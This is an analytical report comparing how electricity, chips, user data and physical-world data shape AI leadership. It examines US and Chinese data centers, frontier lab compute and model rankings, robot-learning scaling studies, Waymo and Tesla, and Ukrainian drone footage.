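OpenAI says the United States can't keep its AI lead if an "electron gap" with China persists. Elon Musk predicts that China will eventually have far more computing power than the rest of the world, partly because it is adding electricity so quickly. Goldman Sachs expects China to have about 400 gigawatts of spare power capacity by 2030, three times what the world's data centers will need (Energy Connects, *Goldman Sees China Power Push Giving It Edge Over US*, 2025).

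The best evidence for the view that electricity decides who leads is how quickly new data centers can connect to the grid. Energy Connects' *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk* describes grid connection as "a non-issue in China" for new data centers, while some American utilities tell developers to expect waits of years.

Ostrovsky argues that energy costs little compared with hardware, so anyone who can pay for the chips can probably pay for the power. A rough calculation supports this. A one-gigawatt site running constantly uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours a year, which costs about $700 million at $80 per megawatt-hour. An older estimate in Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* puts the building at about $10 billion and the chips at about $20 billion. Spread over five years, these come to $6 billion a year, so electricity is about a tenth of the total cost. If the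 chips lose a fifth of their value each year, leaving them idle for a year wastes $4 billion, nearly six times the site's annual electricity bill.

Buyers therefore have good reason to pay almost any price for faster power. In 2024, xAI's data center in Memphis could at first draw only 8 megawatts from the grid, so the company installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines on site. Ostrovsky reports that xAI brought a 140-megawatt data center online in 122 days. But nitrogen dioxide levels in nearby neighborhoods rose sharply after the turbines arrived, and such pollution is one reason voters oppose data centers.

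An approach that works for one buyer may not work if all buyers try it at once. American investment in gas power tripled in 2025, but Carbon Brief's *AI boom means US is now ‘investing more’ in fossil-fuel power* attributes part of the increase to soaring turbine prices, so not all of the extra money went to additional turbines. Batteries can cover gaps of only a few hours.

Flexible use could help much sooner. Grids are built to meet a few hours of extreme demand each year and have spare power most of the rest of the time. Ostrovsky reports that data centers could free up 76 gigawatts by cutting their annual consumption by 0.25 percent, entirely at peak times, which is equivalent to each site switching off completely for about 22 hours a year. CFR, a New York foreign-policy think tank, cites a Duke University study that found room for roughly 100 gigawatts without new power plants or grid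 upgrades.

These figures describe what the grid could carry if data centers cooperated, which few do yet. Training runs need steady power, and Ostrovsky acknowledges that data centers would already be doing this if it were easy. A national total also doesn't show whether the lines to a particular site have room. Epoch AI's case is therefore stronger on cost than on timing, since companies can afford the power but many will still have to wait for it.

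### What has been built

American data center capacity is still expanding very fast, but many projects are delayed. The research company IIR Energy expected about 37 gigawatts to open in 2027. Business Report's *The US data center boom isn’t dying* reports that developers had not begun clearing land for about 20 of those gigawatts by August 4, 2026. A typical project takes 18 months once clearing begins, so another company, SynMax, expects completions only in the low 20s of gigawatts that year.

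Goldman Sachs found that about 72 percent of data centers due within a year have historically opened on time, but it expects only about 60 percent of the capacity due in the next year to do so. It most often blames shortages of equipment and labor, while Business Report calls access to electricity the biggest obstacle. These explanations overlap, since a transformer shortage is also a power problem.

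Abilene is a useful example because OpenAI has strong reasons to build quickly. The plan was to reach 1.2 gigawatts by mid-2026, but Epoch AI counted only 0.3 gigawatts in operation that April. Oracle, which is developing the site with OpenAI, had discussed expanding it from eight buildings to as many as 20. The Information reported that the Texas grid operator could supply power to only eight until new transmission lines were ready. MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* reports that the partners have since declined to expand the site. They also halted projects in Britain and Norway.

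Epoch AI finds that the record for power capacity at a single data center site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The world's AI data centers totaled about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, so even a disappointing year of American construction adds a lot to that total.

### When power runs out first, and when chips do

A country can use only as many chips as it can both obtain and power. In the United States, these two limits are fairly close. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips for 2026 will need about 18 gigawatts worldwide if each draws 1.2 kilowatts and data centers need 2.5 times that per chip in total. Google's and Amazon's chips need power too, as do ordinary data centers. U.S. annual completions in the low 20s of gigawatts therefore leave little slack, even though some of these chips will go abroad.

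Chips are probably a tighter limit than power for now, as CNAS argues. But power would become the scarcest input if memory companies and TSMC expanded faster than developers could open new sites, and a moratorium in Texas would make that more likely. An American company would then have little use for extra chips until it found a site with enough power to run them.

China is a long way from that point. Even at 2 kilowatts each, including cooling and networking, the 1.5 million AI chips Huawei will make in 2026 would need only about 3 gigawatts. Using all 280 gigawatts in Rhodium Group's figure would take 140 million such chips, more than 90 times as many.

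Forecasts of how much electricity China's data centers will use are therefore much lower than what its grid could supply. In *China's data center capacity set to top 60 GW by 2030*, Selvaraju, Deng and colleagues expect total capacity to grow from 32 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to about 60 by 2030, with data centers using 289 billion kilowatt-hours a year. In *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times, Li (2026) cites official projections of about 800 billion. Even the higher figure is an average of only 91 gigawatts, about a third of what Rhodium Group thinks China could provide.

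The Chinese government is looking for ways to use renewable power that has too few buyers. Ma (2026), in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?*, thinks Beijing wants data centers to absorb it.

Plentiful electricity lets China make better use of inefficient chips. At $80 per megawatt-hour, a data center that needs 2.5 times as much power to match a one-gigawatt American site pays about $1 billion more a year for electricity, which is affordable next to the cost of the hardware. China's electricity supply helps less abroad, where Goujon and colleagues expect Chinese chips to struggle in countries that are short of power.

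At home, what China lacks is something to plug in. Even a million of Nvidia's H200 chips would need less than 2 gigawatts.

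## Have companies with the most users built the best models?

AI companies differ widely in how many users and chips they have, so comparing their models is a rough test of the two views. If behavioral data decided who builds the best models, Apple and Meta should lead, because they reach billions of people. If compute decided it, the companies with the most chips should lead.

### Eight companies compared

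The number of chips a company owns is a poor measure of the compute its AI laboratory can use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute from cloud companies, while Google and Meta own far more than their laboratories use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates how much compute five American laboratories used for research, training and inference at the end of 2025.

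The OpenAI figure is the firmest because the company disclosed that its data centers had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity. In *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Epoch AI converts this capacity to 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. The conversion assumes that OpenAI's chips matched the mix Nvidia was selling each year and uses the power each type draws in a server. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gave 1.64 million. The Anthropic figure is weaker because it relies on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts. Google's and Meta's figures are weaker still because outsiders have to guess how each parent company divides its chips.

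The last column of the table gives each company's place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index on November 17, 2026, based on *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The current version of the index combines nine tests of skills such as office work, programming, physics and factual knowledge (Artificial Analysis, *Comparison of Models*). Most of the information on data holdings comes from Taboga. The user figures measure different things and mostly come from the companies. Doubao's comes from Caixin Global (2025).

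| Company | Users | Behavioral data | Compute used, end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Place on the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 1 billion a week (mid-2026) | Chats and ratings from ChatGPT | 1.74 million | Second |
| Google | 750 million a month for the Gemini app (end of 2025) | Searches, YouTube viewing | 1.58 million, of about 5 million owned | Third |
| Meta | More than 3.5 billion a day across its apps (end of 2025) | Activity on Facebook and Instagram | 1.00 million, of about 2.3 million owned | Behind the first three |
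| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | About 600 million a month on X and Grok (January 2026) | Posts and connections on X, programmers' use of Cursor | 0.62 million | Behind the first three |
| Anthropic | No official count; mainly business customers | Use of Claude by businesses | 1.19 million | First |
| ByteDance | 172 million a month for its assistant Doubao (December 2025) | Viewing and shopping on Douyin, the Chinese TikTok | Part of China's 2 million, plus rentals | Behind the first three |
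| DeepSeek | No official count | Chats with its own assistant | Part of China's 2 million, plus rentals | Behind the first three |
| Apple | More than 2.5 billion devices in use (January 2026) | Purchases and device use, much of it kept on the device | No estimate | Builds on Google's Gemini |

The three laboratories with the most compute hold the first three places in the table. Google is the only one of the three companies with the widest reach to place in the top three. The table therefore fits the case for compute better than the case for behavioral data.

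Five laboratories are a very small sample, though, and if compute had no effect, the three with the most would still fill the top three places by chance one time in ten. The match is also recent. On September 2, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Meta's best model at 62 on an earlier version of the index, behind only two Claude models. OpenAI's and SpaceXAI's best models both scored 61.

The order at the top also depends on the test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, even though it did badly in software engineering. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports the same split between OpenAI's and Anthropic's previous models. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but lost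 by 164 to 167 on software. Anthropic and OpenAI still hold the first two places on most such lists, although Anthropic has hardly any consumer reach.

### Meta's slump and recovery

Meta is the strongest counterexample to the idea that users make a company's models better. In May 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told shareholders that the Meta AI assistant had a billion monthly users. At the time, the assistant's models were falling behind those of Meta's rivals. According to *Life After Llama*, Meta then went a year without introducing a new model.

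Meta also had plenty of chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Meta owned about a tenth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, more than OpenAI rented. But in mid-2025, roughly half of Meta's compute ran the systems that choose posts, videos and advertisements. Meta credits those systems with much of a 30 percent rise in the time people spend watching videos on Instagram. Its behavioral data was therefore very valuable, but mainly for predicting what people will watch, which is a different skill from writing code or solving a physics problem.

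In mid-2025 Meta set up a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Zuckerberg recruited leading researchers with very large pay packages and promised the division as much compute as any competitor had. Nine months later it released Muse Spark, which ranked fourth on the index. Later versions scored 53 in July, 57 in August and 61 in September.

Meta's apps had billions of users throughout, so the number of users can't explain either the slump or the recovery. The researchers, the management and the laboratory's share of Meta's chips all changed at about the same time, so it's impossible to say which mattered most. But the episode suggests that a company can waste a great deal of compute as well as data.

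The recovery may also have been less complete than it looked. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* gives the September model 37 points on the current, harder version of the index, below the median of 44 for comparable models. That score can't be compared with its earlier 62, which came from a different version, but the model did fall relative to others, partly because newer ones had come out. Meta's successor model, Muse Wonder, still trails those of the three leading companies. Meta does better on value. Artificial Analysis lists only Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic as having models with the best score available for their cost.

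### Anthropic and SpaceXAI

Anthropic had a strong model before it had much compute. At the end of 2024 it used about 209,000 H100-equivalents, roughly half as many as OpenAI. In the scores Kaplan published, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released that June, was slightly ahead of GPT-4o, although OpenAI's o1 overtook it within months.

Anthropic's customers are mostly businesses, especially ones that want help with programming. They use Claude heavily, but by default Anthropic doesn't train on what they enter. This suggests that its users contribute mainly money, and that much of what it learns about programming has to come from practice tasks and its own staff, though Anthropic doesn't publish its training recipes.

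xAI took the opposite route and built chips first. Its two Colossus data centers in Memphis had about 550,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and it owned most of the compute it used, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic. It also had the posts on X, the social network under the same ownership. Its Grok 4.6 matched OpenAI's best model in early September 2026, so the strategy produced a good model.

xAI did not attract enough customers to use all of its data center capacity. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that xAI had agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. This is more than twice what Anthropic spent on cloud computing in 2025. Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic is paying a large premium. If the whole sum were for Colossus 1, the price would be about $5.70 an hour for each H100-equivalent, nearly three times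 what Epoch AI thinks Anthropic paid in 2024. The real price is lower because the sum also covers part of Colossus 2.

SpaceX, which now owns xAI, also rents capacity to Google. It is still pursuing its own models and plans to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. In a separate deal, xAI and Cursor agreed to share Colossus compute and develop models together, and SpaceX acquired an option to buy Cursor. Taboga now lists records of programmers' work in Cursor among xAI's private data. A company with spare chips could therefore trade compute for good behavioral data.

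### DeepSeek on a small budget

DeepSeek, an affiliate of a Chinese hedge fund, had no large platform when it released its R1 model in January 2025. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and science. According to Taboga, training the base model cost an estimated $5.6 million and the reinforcement learning about $294,000. The Stanford AI Index estimated that the compute used to train GPT-4 cost about $79 million, and that the compute for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model cost about $170 million.

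The comparison makes DeepSeek look better than it should. DeepSeek's figure leaves out earlier research and trial runs, and later analysts have doubted it. DeepSeek also trained its model about two years after OpenAI trained GPT-4, so it could use methods that others had published in the meantime. A company can spend much less when it doesn't have to develop the methods itself, so part of DeepSeek's apparent skill comes from having trained its model later.

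DeepSeek has not kept its place. Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, reported in August 2026 that Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 scored 52 on the index, one point behind DeepSeek's newest model. Qwen 3.8 has 27 billion parameters, while DeepSeek's model has 1.7 trillion. The leader that month, Claude Opus 5, scored 63 (Artificial Analysis, 2026), and Moonshot's Kimi K3 had scored 57 in July. DeepSeek's founder told investors in May that a shortage of compute was to blame. DeepSeek's history suggests that a talented team with little compute and few users can come close to the leaders for a while, but not that it can pass them.

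### What platform reach does

A model's score on an index does not depend on how many people use it. Reach affects how many people try a product and how many keep using it. Meta AI reached a billion monthly users with a model that few experts would have chosen, because Meta could put the assistant into WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook, Messenger and its smart glasses without persuading anyone to install an app.

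ByteDance has done something similar in China. Caixin Global attributes Doubao's success partly to traffic from Douyin, and partly to its handling of images and sound and its links with ByteDance's cloud and shopping services. By December 2025, the company's models processed more than 50 trillion tokens a day. That is about 290,000 a day for each of Doubao's monthly users, so people can't have typed most of them. The total shows how heavily customers use the models, but is little help in judging how much ByteDance can learn from them.

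Bundling works partly because customers buy more than a model. According to Taboga, the other parts include the software that runs the model through a long task, the tools it can use, a search system that supplies current information, enough chips to answer quickly, and a contract with someone to hold responsible. Downloading an open-weight model provides none of these. Customers who switch also have to set up their tools and permissions again.

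Investors seem to agree that apps, cloud services and customer relationships protect a company. Over the days around Kimi K3's release, Zhipu's shares fell 35 percent and MiniMax's 17 percent, while Tencent's and Alibaba's fell about 1 percent. All four develop models, but Tencent and Alibaba also have these other assets. Taboga cautions that other news moved markets in those days.

Reach gives companies much less protection where switching is easy. Between May and September 2025, closed models handled about 80 percent of the tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace that lets software developers send requests to many companies' models through one connection. They did so although they cost around six times as much as open models that performed about 90 percent as well. By July 2026, closed models from the four leading American laboratories handled only 23 percent. Their use had grown nearly fortyfold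 in 18 months, but use of open models had grown much faster. Developers on OpenRouter are probably more willing to switch than most people. The Google users in Allcott and colleagues' experiment, who mostly stayed where they were, are likely closer to the typical consumer.

Apple has reached a very large number of users without a leading model of its own. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that the next generation of Apple's models would build on Gemini. Bloomberg had reported two months earlier that Apple planned to pay about $1 billion a year, or roughly 40 cents for each device in use. A company that controls the device can, at least for now, rent a strong model cheaply because several suppliers want the business. But it still depends on those suppliers, and in Apple's case Google gains another large group of users.

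### From users to revenue to compute

Users can strengthen a company's models indirectly, even if it never trains on their data. They bring in revenue, which pays for the compute the company needs to run experiments, train models and serve more customers. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calls this a flywheel, but it depends on money rather than the feedback behind data moats. Revenue from users is also easier to replace than their feedback. Google and Meta can pay for chips with advertising, and DeepSeek could draw on a hedge fund.

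Anthropic is the fastest-growing example of this route. Its revenue run rate (recent revenue stated as an annual sum) rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, reached $30 billion by the end of March 2026, and was reportedly approaching $45 billion by May. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's run rate at more than $40 billion in August, up from $13 billion a year earlier. The comparison somewhat favors Anthropic because its figure includes everything customers pay for Claude through cloud companies, while OpenAI for years counted only a fifth of such sales.

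Anthropic's spending on compute then rose to about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and about $6 billion in the second, Epoch AI reports. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts it at nearly $10 billion by the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

In late 2025, Anthropic expected to lose $5.2 billion that year on revenue of $4.5 billion. Epoch AI calculates that its costs were more than twice its revenue. Investors covered the difference because they expected the growth to continue. At its May 2026 pace, Anthropic would take in about $11 billion a quarter, slightly more than its compute cost in the third quarter.

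On this route, what users pay matters more than how many there are. OpenAI's revenue, including business sales, is about $40 a year for each of its billion users. One company that spends $4 million a year on Claude therefore brings in as much revenue as 100,000 average ChatGPT users. Serving users also takes compute away from research, whether or not they pay. OpenAI used about half its compute to serve customers in 2025, or about one H100-equivalent for every 1,150 users.

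Chinese AI companies have many users but earn little money from them. Epoch AI found that the six leading Chinese AI companies earn about 10 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined AI revenue. Their revenue comes from consumer apps, access to models, work for businesses and governments, licensing, and the extra cloud and advertising sales that AI brings. If OpenAI and Anthropic together earn about $85 billion a year, the six Chinese companies earn about $8.5 billion in total, less than Anthropic spent on compute in one quarter.

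Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* explains that chat assistants and text models earn little inside China, where customers pay mainly for video generation. A growing share of Chinese laboratories' revenue therefore comes from abroad. Moonshot's annual recurring revenue was about $300 million in June 2026, enough to cover Anthropic's compute bill for less than three days. Zhipu lost 2.36 billion yuan on revenue of 191 million yuan in the first half of 2025. ByteDance can fund Doubao from its other businesses, but independent laboratories have to rely on investors.

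Even a company with plenty of revenue can buy only the chips that exist. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their joint share is 20 percent and their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80 percent within five. After that, their compute could grow no faster than the world's supply, and more revenue would help only if it led manufacturers to produce more chips. Epoch AI already attributes much of a 30 percent rise in AI chip rental prices in 2026 to the two companies' buying.

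## Do factories, robots and weapons produce their own data advantage?

OpenAI and Anthropic trained their first models largely on text that people had already put on the web. But robots have no readily available source of good data on how people handle objects, according to *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*, a news report on the robotics company Generalist. An ordinary video of someone folding a towel doesn't record how hard the fingers pressed or exactly how the wrists turned.

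A developer can get such records only by putting sensors or machines into the world. In robotics, cars and weapons, manufacturing capacity could produce a data advantage, because a company that sells more machines records more of what happens to them. An advantage here means machines that work, drive or fight better than a rival's.

### What more hours of recording buy

Engineers usually teach a robot by imitation. A person steers the robot through a task while a computer records the camera images and the arms' movements, and a model then learns to predict the next movement from the images. Collecting data this way is slow because one operator and one robot can produce at most an hour of data per hour.

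Training data from repeating the same task in the same place adds little. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) measured how well trained robots coped with new rooms and objects. Their scores improved predictably, following a power law, as the training data covered more rooms and objects. Extra demonstrations with the same rooms and objects produced no such pattern. The power law, fitted to only six data points, predicted that a robot would need recordings from 1,191 different pairs of room and object to place a computer mouse almost perfectly anywhere.

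Generalist has collected far more data. In November 2025, Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported a model trained on 270,000 hours of people and machines handling objects, with 10,000 more hours arriving each week. The model's error in predicting the next movement followed

L(D) = (D_c/D)^α

where D is the amount of training data and D_c and α are constants fitted for each task. If α were 0.1, each doubling of the data would cut the error by about 7 percent. Models with a billion parameters soon stopped benefiting from more data, while models with six or seven billion kept improving, so a company also needs enough compute to use what it collects.

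In April 2026, Generalist's *GEN-1* described a successor trained on half a million hours. The company gave each model about an hour of robot data per task and measured how often it succeeded.

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

Generalist ran these tests itself on simple tasks and says that other tasks have not reached 99 percent. It also improved its algorithms and used more compute between the two models, so the extra data explains only part of the gain.

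The base model learned without any robot data. The recordings came from people doing ordinary work while wearing cheap devices, including pincers on their hands. This makes the collection easier to copy than its size suggests. Recording ten thousand hours a week would take 250 people working full time. Even at $50 an hour for wages, equipment and processing, half a million hours would cost $25 million, while leading laboratories spend billions on chips. Finding thousands of different homes and workplaces is probably harder than paying for the hours.

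### Can human video replace robots?

Video from head-worn cameras is cheaper still. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on 20,854 hours of it, mostly from shops, homes, workshops and similar places. Software estimated the position of each hand, and the model learned to predict how the wrists and fingers would move. The model then trained on 100 robot demonstrations for most test tasks, such as unscrewing a bottle cap or moving liquid with a syringe, and 20 for rolling up a shirt. The average score for completing a task, which gives credit for partial success, rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of human video to 0.71 with 20,000.

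*Open-HumanWAM* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared human video with robot recordings as pretraining data for robot models. The researchers assembled 50,000 hours of human video from public collections, pretrained models on different amounts of either kind of data, and then trained every model on the same robot demonstrations. They tested the models on 50 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. When the lighting, clutter and table height varied, a model pretrained on 1,000 hours of human video succeeded 25.9 percent of the time, compared with 22.4 percent for one pretrained on 5,000 hours of robot recordings. With 100 hours of either, the robot recordings gave slightly better results in unfamiliar conditions.

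The likely reason is that the human videos cover many more places and activities than the robot recordings do. However, the comparison used only the view from the robot's head, although robot recordings often include close-up views from the wrists, and a gap of three or four points in a simulator is modest.

In the same study, success followed a simple formula:

success = a + b × log₁₀(hours)

For one version of the model, each tenfold increase in hours added about 16 points in rooms with unfamiliar backgrounds and 10 points when everything varied, but only 4 points under the same conditions as the demonstrations. If this pattern holds, going from 1,000 to 10,000 hours helps as much as going from 10,000 to 100,000. A company that starts late can therefore come close to the leader's performance with a small part of the leader's data, but will need far more data to close the remaining gap.

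The human video also helped physical robots. Ma and colleagues changed the tablecloth and the lighting for four tasks, such as folding towels and tidying a desk. Robots trained without the video succeeded in one of 40 attempts, while those trained with it succeeded in 27.

Dyna Robotics has used the most video. Its press release describes a model pretrained on more than a million hours of human video and no robot data (Dyna Robotics, 2026). *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* reports that, after some training on robots, the company's scores on 14 tasks were 20 percent with 1,000 hours of video, 28 percent with 10,000, 45 percent with 100,000 and 53 percent with a million. One task, turning a key in a lockbox, stayed at zero until 100,000 hours and reached 90 percent at a million. So some skills may appear only at a scale that few companies have reached, although one task is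 weak evidence for this.

Extracting the hand movements from ordinary internet video makes it much more useful. When Ma and colleagues trained a model on 1,000 hours of video alone, it succeeded about 13 percent of the time against new backgrounds, compared with 34.8 percent when half the video had hand movements attached. They discarded more than half of their original 104,000 hours because the hands were out of view, the tracking was unreliable or nothing was happening.

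Developers still need some data from the robot itself. In *Motus2* (2026), robots failed every attempt at five delicate tasks without human video, succeeded 51 percent of the time with it, and reached 84 percent after an extra stage of training on robot data. *Sim-and-Human Co-training for Data-Efficient and Scene-Generalizable Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) offers an explanation. The researchers replaced half of their human demonstrations with ones in which people gripped a bowl in ways the robot never had, but the trained robot still used the grip from its own recordings. It seems to have learned what scenes look like from the human data and what to do from the robot data.

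But the amount of robot data needed can be small, which helps developers without a large fleet. Zheng and colleagues used four hours of robot data covering 344 tasks, alongside 50 hours of people doing the same tasks in front of matching cameras. The model then learned to fold shirts with 88 percent success from one robot demonstration and 100 human ones.

### Practice in simulation

A simulator lets a robot practice without a physical machine, so chips can replace some of the recorded data. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a robot that practiced opening a drawer by reinforcement learning in simulation did at least as well as robots that had only imitated people, with far fewer real demonstrations. *DreamDojo* (2026) learns the simulator itself from 44,000 hours of human video, so its developers don't have to program the physics by hand.

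Simulated demonstrations have improved robot performance so far, but the gains are hard to measure. *DreamFAR* (2026) trained a robot to put three bags of chips into a basket. Adding 75 simulated demonstrations to 75 real ones nearly doubled its score, to 63 percent. The researchers ran only ten trials for each version, and the combined set was also twice as large, so the test doesn't show whether a simulated demonstration is worth as much as a real one. Simulators also tend to model soft materials and friction poorly, and these are what make handling objects difficult.

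### China's factories and training centers

China makes more of the hardware than any other country. Between 2017 and 2023, its share of the world's smartphone exports fell only from 50 to 47 percent, and its share of laptop and tablet exports from 69 to 67 percent, even though companies were trying to move production elsewhere. Using a Morgan Stanley estimate, Goujon and colleagues put Chinese companies at 63 percent of the supply chain for humanoid robots. The bank also estimated that Tesla's Optimus robot would cost $46,000 to build with Chinese parts and $131,000 without them. At those costs, a company that avoided Chinese parts could build about a third as many robots for the same money.

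Making a device doesn't give the manufacturer its data. Chinese factories assemble iPhones, but Apple decides what the phones record and where that data goes. Ordinary industrial robots also produce little useful training data, because most repeat a programmed path. In 2024, for the first time, Chinese suppliers accounted for most of the industrial robots installed in China, and the country's share of world robot exports has more than doubled since 2020. These sales give the companies customers and experience, but not the varied data that improved results in the scaling studies.

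Chinese developers and local governments have therefore set up centers to produce data. In 2025, Reuters visited one in Shanghai run by the robot maker AgiBot, where about 200 operators steered some 100 robots for 17 hours a day through jobs such as folding T-shirts and making sandwiches. If every robot recorded the whole time, the center would produce 620,000 hours of data a year, more than GEN-1's entire training set. The real figure must be lower, since robots break down and operators take breaks.

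The scaling studies give reason to doubt that such a center will produce a lead in proportion to the hours of data it records. It records many repetitions in a few rooms, and data of that kind helps least in new places. Human video outperformed robot data in Ma and colleagues' comparison, and about two-fifths of that robot data came from AgiBot's public recordings.

China's better chance of a data lead comes from selling cheap robots in large numbers, since robots in everyday use encounter problems that nobody thought to stage in training. Goujon and colleagues attribute the drone maker DJI's dominance to Shenzhen's dense network of parts suppliers, which let it try out designs quickly and cut costs below what foreign competitors could match. Robot makers near the same suppliers could do the same. But customers will have to agree to send recordings from their factories and homes back to the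 manufacturer, and foreign governments may object.

### Waymo, Tesla and the value of a mile

Self-driving cars have been collecting data for much longer than robots, so they are a better test of whether the company with the most data wins. Tesla has sold millions of cars with cameras. By early 2026, its customers had driven more than 7 billion miles using its Full Self-Driving software, which steers the car while the driver watches the road. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, has only a few thousand cars, but they carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. Waymo counts more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Tesla's customers had driven at least 25 times as far.

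Tesla is well behind Waymo in driverless service, though it should lead if the volume of behavioral data decided the matter. Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, reports that Waymo averaged 3.90 million driverless miles a week between April and June, while Tesla's best weekly total so far was 558,000. In Austin, Tesla's 438,000 miles in the week ending October 18 passed Waymo's 406,000, but Waymo's figure was an average from the spring, because it publishes its data months later.

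One explanation is that a company learns less from a supervised mile than from a driverless one. When a Tesla driver takes the wheel, the recording shows what the driver did but not whether the software would have recovered. A driverless car has to deal with the whole situation, and its operator has to solve every problem that would otherwise leave it stuck. *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Waymo describes turning a driver-assistance system into a fully driverless one as a "false summit", though Waymo has an interest in saying so.

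Tesla's volume should help most with rare events. Suppose a dangerous situation comes up once in 10 million miles. Waymo's cars would have encountered it about 27 times and Tesla's customers about 700 times. Similarly, a small search engine learns most from rare searches. But Tesla benefits only if its cars detect those moments and send back the relevant video. Waymo can also turn each of its 27 cases into thousands of simulated variations.

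Waymo and Tesla also use different equipment. Waymo's cars combine cameras with lasers, radar and detailed maps, while Tesla's depend mainly on cameras. Better sensors could explain much of Waymo's lead, so the comparison can't isolate the value of data. It does show that Tesla's very large advantage in miles was not enough by itself to put it ahead.

Safety records favor Waymo too. Waymo reports 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety independently studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 through 2024 and found 68 percent fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Austin was the exception, with more crashes than human drivers had there.

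Tesla has driven too few driverless miles for a similar comparison. Compton (2026) reported the company's claim in July, in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*. Waymo says its cars had 55 fewer serious-injury crashes than average drivers would have had, a reduction of 95 percent. This implies that human drivers have about one such crash every 4.7 million miles in Waymo's cities, so an average driver would have more than a 90 percent chance of driving 380,000 miles without one.

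Tesla could still catch up, partly because it builds its own cars while Waymo buys them from other manufacturers. Tesla's driverless total rose from 380,000 miles in July to more than a million by early September (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). If its software becomes safe enough to run without supervision in most cities, Tesla can put far more cars on the road than Waymo can quickly buy, and its factories may be worth more than the 7 billion miles.

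### What Ukraine records

A drone that attacks a vehicle usually sends video to a pilot, who steers it by radio. Jamming often breaks the link in the last few hundred meters. Developers get around this by training a model on combat footage. People draw boxes around the tanks, trucks and guns in thousands of frames, and the model learns to find such objects in new ones. A small computer on the drone can then lock on to the target and finish the flight alone. Footage also helps drones navigate when jamming blocks satellite signals, because software can compare the ground below with stored satellite images or track how far it has shifted between frames.

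Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that automatic guidance of this kind raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent.

Reuters reported in December 2024 that OCHI, a nonprofit Ukrainian system that collects video from more than 15,000 drone crews, had stored about 2 million hours of footage since 2022. That is four times as much as GEN-1's training data. A separate defense ministry system, Avengers, was using AI to spot about 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week.

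Developers need to label the footage before they can use it to train a model to recognize objects. If people marked one frame for every ten seconds of video and spent ten seconds on each, labeling 2 million hours would take another 2 million hours, or a year's work for 1,000 people. Developers therefore have to choose the useful moments, and they can have an existing model draft the labels for people to correct.

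Ukraine also uses its data in diplomacy. In January 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then the new defense minister, said Ukraine would build a system where allies could train their AI models on its combat data. Allies that have not fought a large war recently can't easily get such data any other way. Ukraine gains more by giving them access to its own system than by handing over copies, because it can keep adding new footage and withdraw access.

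### How long battlefield data stays useful

Meta found that judgments about chat replies went out of date within a month. Unlike chat users, an enemy deliberately tries to make the other side's data useless. Bryan Clark and Dan Patt of the Hudson Institute, another think tank, have studied how quickly armies adapt in Ukraine. Patt told Congress in 2024 that Excalibur, an American artillery shell guided by satellite signals, hit its targets 70 percent of the time when Ukraine first used it and 6 percent six weeks later, because Russia had learned to jam it.

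Not all footage goes out of date at that speed. Recordings that teach a drone to fly through a certain kind of jamming may be useless within weeks. Footage of tanks stays useful longer because their shapes change slowly, although crews now cover them with cages, nets and metal sheets that hide their outlines. A continuing supply of new footage is therefore more useful than an archive, and Ukraine's advantage would start to fade when the fighting stopped.

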